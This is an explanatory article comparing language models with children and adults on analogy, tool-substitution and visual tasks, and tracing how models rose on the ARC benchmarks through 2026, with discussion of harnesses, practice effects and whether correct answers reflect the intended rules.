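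Musker and colleagues distinguish a "how-possibly" explanation, which shows one way an ability could arise, from a "how-actually" explanation, which describes how people do it. In their view, language models offer only the first kind of explanation for human analogical reasoning. The models had no built-in machinery for analogies, and most of Llama's training consisted of predicting 15.6 trillion tokens of text. Llama's success suggests that general learning from text can produce much of the ability to reason by analogy, although later training may have contributed too. People probably use a different method, since the order of the lines made so little difference to them. A model could generalise well using a different method from ours, but a method that fails when someone rearranges four lines is brittle.

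## How do models and children compare on tools, pictures and words?

Letter-string problems mostly test whether a solver can use an ordered sequence. Other studies have compared models and children on tasks closer to everyday life, such as finding a substitute for a missing tool, tracing a line through a tangle or completing a verbal analogy. Children did better on several of these tasks, but many of the models tested are now old, and some of the models' failures had more to do with visual perception than with reasoning.

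### A circle without a compass

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, gave 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models practical problems in which the usual tool was missing. In one of them, the solver has to draw a circle without a compass, using one of three objects:

- a ruler, which people associate with a compass but which is no help with a curve
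- a teapot with a round bottom, which one could trace around
- a stove, which is irrelevant

The right choice is the teapot. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers offered the same objects but asked which would "go best" with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. A solver who always picks the most closely associated object will therefore do well on the matching question and badly on the tool question.

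| Group | Matching question | Tool question |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Guessing would give a score of 33%. The older OpenAI model text-davinci-003 scored far below that on the tool question, so it wasn't guessing and probably chose the associated object most of the time. GPT-4 came much closer to the children. The nine-point gap between GPT-4 and the children is less than twice the standard error (about five points), so it could be due to chance. The 20-point gap between GPT-4 and the adults is too large to be due to chance.

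The models sometimes changed their answers when the three objects were listed in a different order, so the researchers ran each problem in all six orders and averaged the scores. The children watched animations, while the models read text. Animations may make a teapot's round bottom easier to notice, although the researchers report that in ongoing work children also succeeded with text alone.

Some of the problems have debatable answers. In one from an earlier version of the study, *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), the solver has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, using a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The expected answer is the plant pot, because it insulates the hand from the heat, but an adult might hesitate over the choice.

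Yiu and colleagues conclude that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of invention. But GPT-4 scored 17 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo on the tool question, and both learned largely from text. Text evidently contains a lot of information about what objects can do. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current models would do.

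The same researchers tested language models on a virtual version of the blicket machine. Children as young as four explored it and worked out which blocks started it. The researchers then described the children's observations to models including versions of GPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA, and asked which blocks were blickets. The models struggled even though they had the same evidence as the children, so their difficulty can't have come from not knowing which blocks to try. This fits Gopnik's view that models pass on knowledge better than they discover it, though the result again applies only to models of that period.

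### Answers by association

Johnson and colleagues looked for a similar habit in verbal analogies. They compared language models with Dutch children aged 7 to 12 who had answered the same questions in an online learning program. The models did at least as well as the children.

A good score on verbal analogies doesn't show that the solver used the relation. In "foot is to shoe as hand is to …", someone who ignores the first half and names a thing that goes with hands may well give the correct answer, "glove". In the earlier example, the same shortcut gives the wrong answer for the chicken, "egg" instead of "chicken coop". When Johnson and colleagues allowed for this, they found that the models often answered by association, as young children do. But the models' errors were more like one another's than like the children's. The models learned from similar collections of text, so they probably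 picked up similar associations.

In 2024, Opiełka and colleagues tested children, adults and models on ARC puzzles adapted for children. Both children and adults did better than most of the models. When they didn't find the rule, young children and models often copied part of the puzzle, which is another habit they share. The preschoolers who chose a card because it showed an animal they had just seen did something similar.

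Copying is an obvious thing to do when stuck, so it's weak evidence that children and models think alike. In their other wrong answers, people more often showed a partial grasp of the idea, such as the difference between inside and outside, while models more often just combined the grids they had been given.

### Which step fails?

A wrong answer to an analogy could come from any of several steps. Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024), in *KiVA*, therefore tested the steps separately, with pictures of toys and household objects that changed in colour, size or number, or were rotated or reflected. If one toy became two, for example, the questions would be:

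1. What changed? (The number.)
2. How did it change? (There is one more.)
3. Which of three pictures shows a different object changing in the same way?

The solver was asked the second question only after answering the first correctly, but was always asked the third. The study included 42 children aged three to five, who did ten puzzles each, and 250 adults. It also tested four multimodal models, which take pictures as well as text: the December 2024 version of o1, GPT-4V (2023) and two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS.

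The models did best on the first question, where all except LLaVA-1.5 beat the children at recognising that an object had rotated or changed colour. Their accuracy generally fell on the second question and further on the third. Children stayed well above chance on all three, and adults were nearly perfect. The best model, o1, was strongest on colour and size, but it did worse than the children on number and reflection.

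Yiu and colleagues conclude that models can have the correct rule and still fail to apply it to a new object. To check this, they gave the models the correct rule for some of the puzzles about number, rotation and reflection, and the models still often chose the wrong picture.

That check may instead point to poor visual perception. A model that has been told the object turns by 90 degrees has no rule left to infer and only has to see which picture shows that turn. The models were also poor at specifying rotations in the second question, where they had to tell a quarter turn from a half turn.

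Other results from the study suggest that the models also have trouble perceiving the pictures. Whenever an object stayed the same, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS reported that it had changed. When o1 received the pictures separately instead of joined into one image, it got better at applying changes of colour, size and number, though not rotations or reflections. Separating the pictures doesn't make the rule easier to infer, so the improvement suggests that o1 had trouble perceiving the joined image.

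Another group of children, who went straight to the third question, did worse than those who had first been asked what changed and how. Adults who weren't asked those questions were just as accurate but slower. As in the experiments with wizards and "jiggies", young children used a relation more reliably when something drew their attention to it. The puzzles that children found hard also tended to be hard for o1.

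In a harder version, KiVA-adults, the new object no longer began with the same colour, size, direction or number as the one in the example. None of the ten children who tried it did better than chance, while adults remained nearly perfect and o1 came close to adults only on colour. The children may have been able to apply the rules only in the conditions in which they had seen them, which critics would call brittle in a model. But the harder version also added new changes, such as 45-degree turns and multiplying the number of objects, which may have been too difficult for small children anyway.

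### One tiger without ears

Some visual puzzles need hardly any abstraction. EvalScope's *baby vision* gives an example from a test called BabyVision. The picture shows seven rows of seven tigers, all alike except for one that has no ears. The solver has to say where that tiger is, and the answer is the fourth row, seventh column.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collected 388 such tasks, based on textbooks and standardised visual tests for children. It tested 16 adults, all with university degrees, and 11 leading models. The best model, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, against 94.1% for the adults. The table shows how three of the models did on each kind of task.

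| Kind of task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting small differences | 92% | 46% | 27% | 14% |
| Following lines and paths | 95% | 43% | 35% | 14% |
| Picturing things in three dimensions | 95% | 54% | 35% | 13% |
| Finding visual patterns | 98% | 54% | 55% | 17% |
| All tasks | 94% | 50% | 34% | 14% |

One of the hardest tasks was to count the cubes in a stack, including hidden ones. The adults made no mistakes, but no model got more than 21% right.

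The researchers chose 20 tasks that fitted into a 45-minute lesson and gave them to 20 children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 percentage points. Because that gap is only about four tasks and all the children came from one school, the exact age at which children overtake Gemini is uncertain. The much larger gap between models and adults on the full test is more certain.

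Chen and colleagues blame what they call a verbalisation bottleneck. They think models turn a picture into words before reasoning about it, and so lose whatever is hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of an edge. In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. A person would follow each line with a finger. Gemini described the cup's line as going left, curving down and running along the bottom, but it switched to another line at a crossing. It matched the cup to the apple core's bin and the apple core to the cup's.

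The researchers trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning on 1,400 similar puzzles to see whether this would help. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score for following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. The researchers suggest that this kind of training mainly teaches a model to write longer and better-organised reasoning, which is little help with a task so hard to put into words.

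If words are the obstacle, a model that can draw its answer should do better. The researchers adapted 280 of the tasks for image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. The best one, NanoBanana-Pro, scored only 18.3% overall, and none of the three they tested could draw a path through a maze or trace a tangled line. This shows that removing the need for words isn't enough, but it doesn't refute the explanation, because those systems may be weaker in other ways.

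### How quickly the gap closed

BabyVision scores rose quickly in 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, a description of an open model released that summer, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%. Claude Fable 5 was less than four points behind the adults Chen and colleagues tested. The children took only the 20-item version, so these scores can't be matched to a child's age.

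These models could run Python programs, which can enlarge part of a picture, measure distances or compare two shapes exactly. GPT-4 similarly used code to count along a shuffled alphabet. Developers may also have trained the newer models on similar puzzles. The test has been public since January, and its pictures came from the web.

A model's performance also depends on how it receives a picture. A multimodal model divides a picture into patches and turns them into visual tokens, which it processes along with the text. *ResVision* (November 2026) describes a method that enlarges finely detailed pictures before this step and then lets the model zoom in on parts of them. The method raised Kimi K3's average score on 29 visual benchmarks, including BabyVision, from 75.7% to 79.0% with no further training. Enlarging a picture adds no information, so some of Kimi K3's mistakes must have come from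 how it received the picture.

A counting experiment helps explain the improvement. The researchers showed another model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, strips ten visual tokens wide, each containing between 6 and 20 objects. It counted at least 93% of the strips correctly when there were fewer than ten objects, 27% when there were exactly ten and none when there were more. Yet a simple statistical program could read the correct number from the network's internal activity every time, so the information was in the network but the model couldn't use it in its answer.

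This partly supports Chen and colleagues, since something is lost between the picture and the words. But if enlarging a picture can recover some of it, the loss is at least partly due to how finely the model samples the picture rather than to the limits of language. The method raised the average score of each of four models by 3.4 to 4.9 points, so most of their errors remained.

Zooming in can also make it harder for a model to tell where a detail belongs in a picture. On 50 BabyVision pictures, Qwen located an enlarged detail within the scene 72% of the time when it also had the whole picture, but only 40% to 58% when it had the detail alone. ResVision therefore shows the model both the whole picture and the enlarged detail.

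Newer models also need less help with some visual tasks. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), a September comparison of six leading models, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 in two-dimensional spatial reasoning, reaching human performance. All six models were good at recognising, matching and counting objects, but their visual and spatial reasoning was less consistent.

### Sight or abstraction?

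BabyVision gives little evidence about fluid abstraction, even though it produced the largest gaps between models and people. Finding a tiger without ears doesn't require inferring a rule. The visual pattern tasks come closest to testing abstraction, and GPT-5.2 scored about 20 points higher on them than on any other category. Its low overall score came mainly from tasks that depended on seeing accurately.

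Models often missed the relation that mattered even when they received the tool problems, blicket observations and verbal analogies as text, so poor visual perception can't explain those failures. The letter strings were also text, and Stevenson and colleagues found that children handled a new alphabet better than models did. But on some of these tasks the children's advantage was small or absent. GPT-4 came within nine points of children on tools, and the models in Johnson and colleagues' study matched or beat children on verbal analogies.

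On the text tasks, solvers who miss the relation tend to choose the option most closely associated with the item in the question, such as the ruler for the compass or the egg for the chicken. Young children do this too, but less as they get older. Among the models in the tool study, GPT-4 did it much less than text-davinci-003, so the tendency isn't fixed in models either. The tool problems need only a few lines of text, so it would be easy to check whether the models of late 2026 still do this.

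*ARCANA* (October 2026), a benchmark for abstraction and analogy, gave models its puzzles either in language alone or with pictures as well. Most models did worse with the pictures, although GPT-5.2 did better with them if typing errors were ignored. So for most models, trouble with pictures can hide some of their ability to reason, as it did for o3 on coloured grids.

Even the strongest models solved only some of the puzzles when the pictures were removed. Models that came up with a correct analogy also tended to reach the correct answer, which suggests that some failures came from not finding the analogy, a failure of abstraction. In a few categories, mostly those requiring precise manipulation, some models matched or beat the average person.

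## Do high ARC scores show that models can handle novelty?

ARC, the series of puzzles that François Chollet began in 2019, should give better evidence about abstraction than a search for an earless tiger. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to infer from a few examples. Language models did badly on ARC for years, but by December 2026 the best of them had scored above 90% on all three versions. How strongly these scores suggest that models can handle novelty depends on how the models solved the puzzles.

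### One puzzle, one rule

Here is a small puzzle in the style of ARC, with 0 for an empty cell, 3 for green and 4 for yellow:

```
Example input        Example output
3 3 3 0 3 3 3        3 3 3 0 3 3 3
3 0 3 0 3 0 0        3 4 3 0 3 0 0
3 3 3 0 3 3 3        3 3 3 0 3 3 3

New input            Answer
0 3 3 3 3 0 3        0 3 3 3 3 0 3
0 3 0 0 3 0 3        0 3 4 4 3 0 3
0 3 3 3 3 0 3        0 3 3 3 3 0 3
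```

The rule is to fill closed green shapes with yellow. The right-hand shape in the example has a gap, so it stays empty. Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, ten colours and a few examples.

Chollet expected memory to be little help, because the rule for one puzzle doesn't solve the next. Each puzzle also gives too few examples for the usual kind of statistical learning, and the organisers hide the puzzles used for official scores. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), solvers need no background beyond core knowledge, meaning basic ideas about objects and space, such as that a closed shape has an inside.

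### How the first two versions fell

The earliest successes came from program search, which needs no neural network. Programmers write a library of simple operations, such as rotating a grid, cropping it or filling closed shapes. The computer tries combinations of these until it finds one that turns every example input into the right output, then applies it to the new grid. A library of 100 operations allows 10,000 two-step programs but 10 billion five-step ones, so the search usually works only when the rule is short. The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles this way, and program search remained the dominant method for the next three years.

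Test-time training, the breakthrough of 2024, gives a trained network a little more training on each puzzle before it answers. A program could make dozens of practice items from the example above by rotating, mirroring and recolouring the grids. The network trains on these items, which changes its weights slightly, and then predicts the output for the new grid. It trains only on the examples that any solver gets, so it never has access to the answer. ARC Prize reports that this method scored 53.5% on the hidden puzzles of ARC's first version. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, gives 55.5% for the best contest entry of 2024.

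Making language models larger did much less. According to ARC Prize, even the base models of March 2026 did poorly on the first version. Scores improved with reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3 in late 2024. A reasoning model can write down a candidate rule, such as "fill every green shape", reject it because the shape with a gap contradicts it, and try a narrower one. Developers also built this cycle into external software that collects candidate solutions, checks them and sends the failures back to the model for another attempt. ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop".

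ARC Prize released a second version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. People take about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version. The best contest entry of 2025, from a team at NVIDIA, scored 24%. It used a 4-billion-parameter network, test-time training and practice on computer-generated puzzles. That December, a refinement system from the company Poetiq scored a verified 54%, according to IntuitionLabs. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both versions, as Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Four teams then passed 85% in the 2026 contest, which no contest entry had done before. Yi-Chia Chen's winning system scored 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet connection, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

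Program search like that used in 2020 doesn't predict tokens, so its success isn't evidence about language models. Reasoning models do everything by writing tokens, including proposing and rejecting rules. Test-time training can be token-based too, if the network predicts the cells of a grid one token at a time. But it updates the network's weights for each new task, which violates the second premise of Chollet and Watson's argument, that the curve stops changing once training ends. Someone who accepts that argument could say that it succeeds by getting round the limits of a fixed network. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores are harder to explain this way, because a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it.

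### Practice on lookalikes

ARC Prize itself distrusts the high scores on the first two versions. Hiding the test puzzles stops a model from memorising the answers, but the hidden puzzles are similar in kind to the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could take advantage of that:

1. Ask a model to invent more puzzles like the public ones.
2. Have it solve them, and check the solutions automatically.
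3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
4. Repeat, until millions of puzzles cover most of the rules that the hidden set is likely to contain.

ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. It cites reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think that included the words "Target is Green (3)". The prompt didn't mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour, yet the model used ARC's colour code correctly. This strongly suggests that ARC puzzles were in its training data, but it doesn't show that the model had practised on millions of similar ones.

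Many language models also show signs of plain memorisation. According to The Decoder, Poetiq observed that they do significantly worse on puzzles that ARC Prize holds back than on public ones.

A model can practise on tasks similar to the test without becoming brittle. Lake and Baroni's network could learn new words from a few examples because it had practised on many similar grammars. But practice does lower a model's intelligence by Chollet's definition, which divides by experience. A person who solves an ARC puzzle in 30 seconds, by contrast, has usually never seen one before.

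### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do, what the coloured shapes are or how to win, so the player has to work all this out by experimenting and then carry out a plan. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

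The designers used no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. They also considered two of their games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level without having seen the game before. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game. A typical person would probably not solve them all.

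A model's score depends on how many moves it needs as well as on whether it wins. The original rule, as described in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, was

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1.

If the human figure is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 0.1², or 1%. A model that took 20 actions would score 25%. Squaring the ratio further lowers the score of a model that tries everything until something works. In official runs, ARC Prize also stops a model at five times the human median, so if the median is 10, the 100-action attempt would end at 50 actions and score zero.

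"Human actions" originally meant the number of actions taken by the second-best of the ten players. By April, ARC Prize had replaced this with roughly the median number among players who finished the level. It also raised the cap on the ratio to 1.15, so that very efficient play on one level can make up for slightly inefficient play on another, though no game can score more than 100%.

Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth of the total and the last for a third. A model that matched the human figure on the first level of every such game but completed no others would score 6.7%. At launch, no frontier model reached 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest under the revised rule, at 0.5%, compared with 0.25% under the original. The easier baseline therefore explains very little of the later scores.

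### From under 1% to 100%

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring of 2026 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%. These were the later results:

| Model | Published (2026) | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
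| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The figures for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). A harness is the software that gives a model its inputs, memory and tools. Scores are comparable only within a column. Constantin points out that many reports compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness (*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, 2026).

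Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI, even after models learned to finish the games. But it later reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved and its effort set to the maximum, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is a demanding comparison because the median only includes people who completed the level.

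However, people had little reason to use fewer moves, because ARC Prize paid them $5 for each game they solved, however many moves they took. The measure also excludes reasoning and cost. A model can think at length before each move without lowering its score. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while a human attempt cost ARC Prize about $13. Still, the result shows that GPT-6 Astra needed very little experience of a game to learn it.

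GPT-6 Astra's notes suggest that it worked out rules and used them to plan, which a score alone can't show. In one game, where the player lengthens and shortens coloured mechanisms, it invented a shorthand and wrote plans such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, in which 8 and 10 stand for colours. In another, it kept track of its position with `P=(24,20), empty, facing west`. ARC Prize had seen other models take notes, but found these more precise and compact. On the static puzzles, a model can produce a correct grid by using an unintended rule, a problem that the related tests ConceptARC and PotARCin address.

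GPT-6 Astra got further when it could run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find its way, then added others to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against the screen. ARC Prize treats these results separately because the human players had no such tools.

### Did the harness supply the ability?

GPT-6 Astra's scores on the two harnesses differ by 37 points. The standard harness discards a model's hidden reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model wrote in its reply. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the older part of the record when it gets too long (compaction).

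Constantin concludes that the near-perfect score came from the harness. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the standard harness. The developers of Strands Agents, an agent toolkit, report a larger jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%. Those two scores may not be directly comparable, because the public games are easier than the hidden ones used for official scores.

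OpenAI's explanation is that the standard harness discards a model's reasoning after each move, leaving it only its notes. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. A person who could remember only what they had written down would probably play badly too.

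ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard harness, which Alberto quotes, also supports OpenAI's explanation. It found that the model almost always worked out a game's core mechanics. In one game, the model worked out that it had to park a tile on one track while it moved another. It lost later, when it had to combine what it had learned into a long plan, as would a player who kept losing track of what they were doing.

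The other is an oddity in GPT-6 Astra's results:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard harness, the model did twice as well with no hidden reasoning as with a little, possibly because it did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which that harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, which keeps everything after each move, the effort setting made almost no difference.

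Preserved reasoning and compaction contain no information about the games. The model still has to discover the rules, so the Provider Adapter, unlike a harness designed around particular games, can't have supplied the abstraction. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built such a harness using three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1% in a version of the game TR87. In another game, BP35, the model scored 0 with or without it.

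ARC Prize presents this as evidence that hand-built strategies work on familiar games and don't transfer to unfamiliar ones. But TR87 may not have been a familiar game, because it isn't among the three that the paper lists as the harness's targets. If the researchers hadn't seen it either, their harness worked on one new game and failed completely on another. Either way, the 97.1% score shows that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and use the controls, so neither of those held it back.

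Chollet takes much the same position. In a response quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided that developers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

Still, one can reasonably object that memory was part of the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report on the previous year's contest, lists memory, exploration and planning among the capabilities that the new games would require. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to win with the standard harness, where deciding what to write down is part of the challenge. A model that scores 62.7% with that harness is not yet good at making those decisions.

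The Provider Adapter seems the fairer condition for comparing models with people, because the people could remember what they had tried. But the case for progress doesn't depend on it, since the best score on the standard harness alone rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in December. Memory also can't explain why GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when GPT-5.6 Sol, with similar settings in OpenAI's own test, scored only 38.3%, so most of that difference must come from the models.

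### Could practice explain the rise?

ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but doesn't claim that the model has general intelligence. The games are small and fully predictable, with fixed goals, while much of the real world is open-ended.

It is still unclear whether developers trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize anticipated this problem. Its paper describes training on large numbers of similar games as a form of overfitting, and the official leaderboard is meant for models that haven't been trained this way. But ARC Prize can't inspect a company's training data, and 25 of the games have been public since March. A developer could use them as templates for thousands more, and games are easy to use in reinforcement learning because the program itself detects a win.

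According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of the 2026 contest with 72.56%, on hidden games and without an internet connection. ARC Prize describes an earlier entry from the same team, which led the contest in June and used a small open language model that played by writing and running Python. Contest entries are built for this one test, so a system can score high without having broad abilities.

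Memorised solutions can't explain these results. ARC Prize made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately gave them different mechanics, so a model that had memorised every public game would still have to work out the hidden ones. Practice could only help with those by teaching something more general, such as which experiments to try first in a new game and how to recognise a goal. That is close to the skill ARC-AGI-3 was meant to measure. Many of the people ARC Prize tested had presumably played video games before, too.

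The result also bears on Chollet and Watson's claim that success depends entirely on familiarity, because ARC Prize designed the hidden games to be new and published its reasons for thinking so in advance. However, it compared the games only with one another and with existing video games, not with whatever AI developers had generated in private. Anyone who now says that the games were familiar to GPT-6 Astra needs evidence that the model trained on something like them.

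So practice could explain why scores rose so quickly, but the models may still have inferred the rules. Practice matters more when judging efficiency. A person learns one of these games in about eight minutes, perhaps with some experience of other games, while a model may have played thousands or millions. Until developers disclose how much practice their models had, nobody can calculate the ratio in Chollet's definition. The human players came from a range of professions, so the results compare models with adults, not children.

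ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test invention, with tasks that can't be solved by applying known ideas.

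## Does a right answer mean the model found the right rule?

The static ARC puzzles give credit for the right grid, whatever rule the solver used. Exams for people work in much the same way, but they are usually informative because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and good questions catch most of them. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models may not misunderstand things in the same ways, so these questions may not catch their misunderstandings.

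### Defining a concept without being able to use it

Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer them all correctly while misunderstanding the concept. Let f\*(x) be the correct verdict on an example x, and f(x) the solver's verdict. A model has Potemkin understanding, named after the sham villages, if

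f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in the keystone, but f(x) ≠ f\*(x) for some other x.

GPT-4o (2024) correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but failed to produce a rhyme when it had to use the scheme. When asked, it seemed to recognise that the words didn't rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% when asked to edit one. They also misclassified about 28% of examples, where guessing would misclassify 50%. The study reports the 28% as 55% because it doubles the error rate so that 100% means chance. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong,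 argues that the doubling inflates the numbers. The post halves all three figures, although the study's note mentions doubling only for classification.

The post's more serious objection is that the study has no human scores. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition may not prove understanding even in people. The study therefore shows that these models could define concepts they couldn't reliably use, but not how much larger this gap is for models than for people.

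In a second test, which needs no human comparison, researchers asked a model for an example of a concept, then asked it separately whether that was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, while the reasoning model o3-mini (2025) did so less than 2% of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 (2025), also a reasoning model, was worse than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 at editing examples, and o3-mini was wrong about a third of the time when grading its own answers to related questions. In one such test, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then disagreed with its own answer.

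### The rules behind the right grids

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) addresses a similar worry about ARC, that a solver who gets one counting puzzle right may not understand counting. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with three test grids per puzzle. In one "sameness" puzzle, the solver keeps only the shapes that match, and in another, only the lines that point the same way. The 480 test grids are meant to be easy. Given three guesses, people solved 83% to 97% of them, depending on the concept, and 73% overall on the first try.

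On the same grids written as numbers, o3 scored 77.1%. The models date from 2025 and could run Python. Beger and colleagues graded by hand the rules that the models and people stated. A rule was "intended" if it captured the concept, "unintended" if it fitted all the examples without capturing the concept, and "wrong" if it didn't fit them. On a sample of rules, pairs of graders agreed about 85% of the time. The table shows only the rules given with correct grids.

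| Solver | Intended | Unintended but valid | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 4% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 10% | 9% |
| o3 | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The human figures exclude about 19% of rules, which people either omitted or wrote too vaguely to grade. If none of these was the intended rule, people's share would fall to 74%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since someone who understood the puzzle can still describe its rule vaguely, but the true gap could be smaller than the one in the table.

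In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, smallest first, break ties by colour code, and remove the first two. The codes are arbitrary labels, but digits have an order and colours don't. Suppose all the shapes are the same size and have these codes:

| Position | Example | New grid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 6 |
| Middle | 8 | 2 |
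| Bottom | 3 | 4 |

In the example, the two lowest codes are 1 and 3, so Gemini's rule correctly removes the top and bottom shapes. In the new grid, the two lowest are 2 and 4, so the rule removes the middle and bottom shapes and leaves the top one. These codes are invented, but Gemini's real rule also fitted the examples and then gave the wrong grid.

The study's figures imply that when o3 stated the intended rule, its grid was correct about 96% of the time. When it stated an unintended rule that fitted every example, its grid was correct only about 55% of the time. Gemini's rates were 95% and 54%. Hard puzzles may lead to both unintended rules and mistakes, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference suggests that fitting the examples is a poor guarantee that a rule will work on a new grid.

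These figures assume that the stated rule is the one the model used. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the rule more than 90% of the time, which supports that assumption. But a model didn't always find the same rule. When they ran 48 of the test grids three times, each model's rules got the same grade in all three runs only a little over half the time.

They also tested the newer GPT-5.2 (2025) by replacing the digits with symbols, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1. Its average score on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell from 79% to 65%, and on ARC-AGI-2 from 23% to 15%. Someone solving the puzzles as coloured grids wouldn't notice the change. The researchers suspect that the model relied too heavily on the standard digits because of its training. The way the symbols split into tokens could also explain part of the drop, but the researchers didn't check this.

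### The same puzzles as pictures

With pictures, a model can have the opposite problem of finding the rule but getting the grid wrong. Python raised o3's score on pictures from 5.6% to 29.2%, but o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the grids. Gemini, also with Python, stated the rule for 23.5% and solved only 5.8%.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate perception from reasoning on three sets of ARC-style puzzles. A model scored higher when it first described each picture in words, without seeing the others, and then used the descriptions to solve the puzzle. When a strong model wrote the descriptions and a weaker one did the reasoning, the pair scored close to the strong model working alone. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and attributed about 80% of failures to perception.

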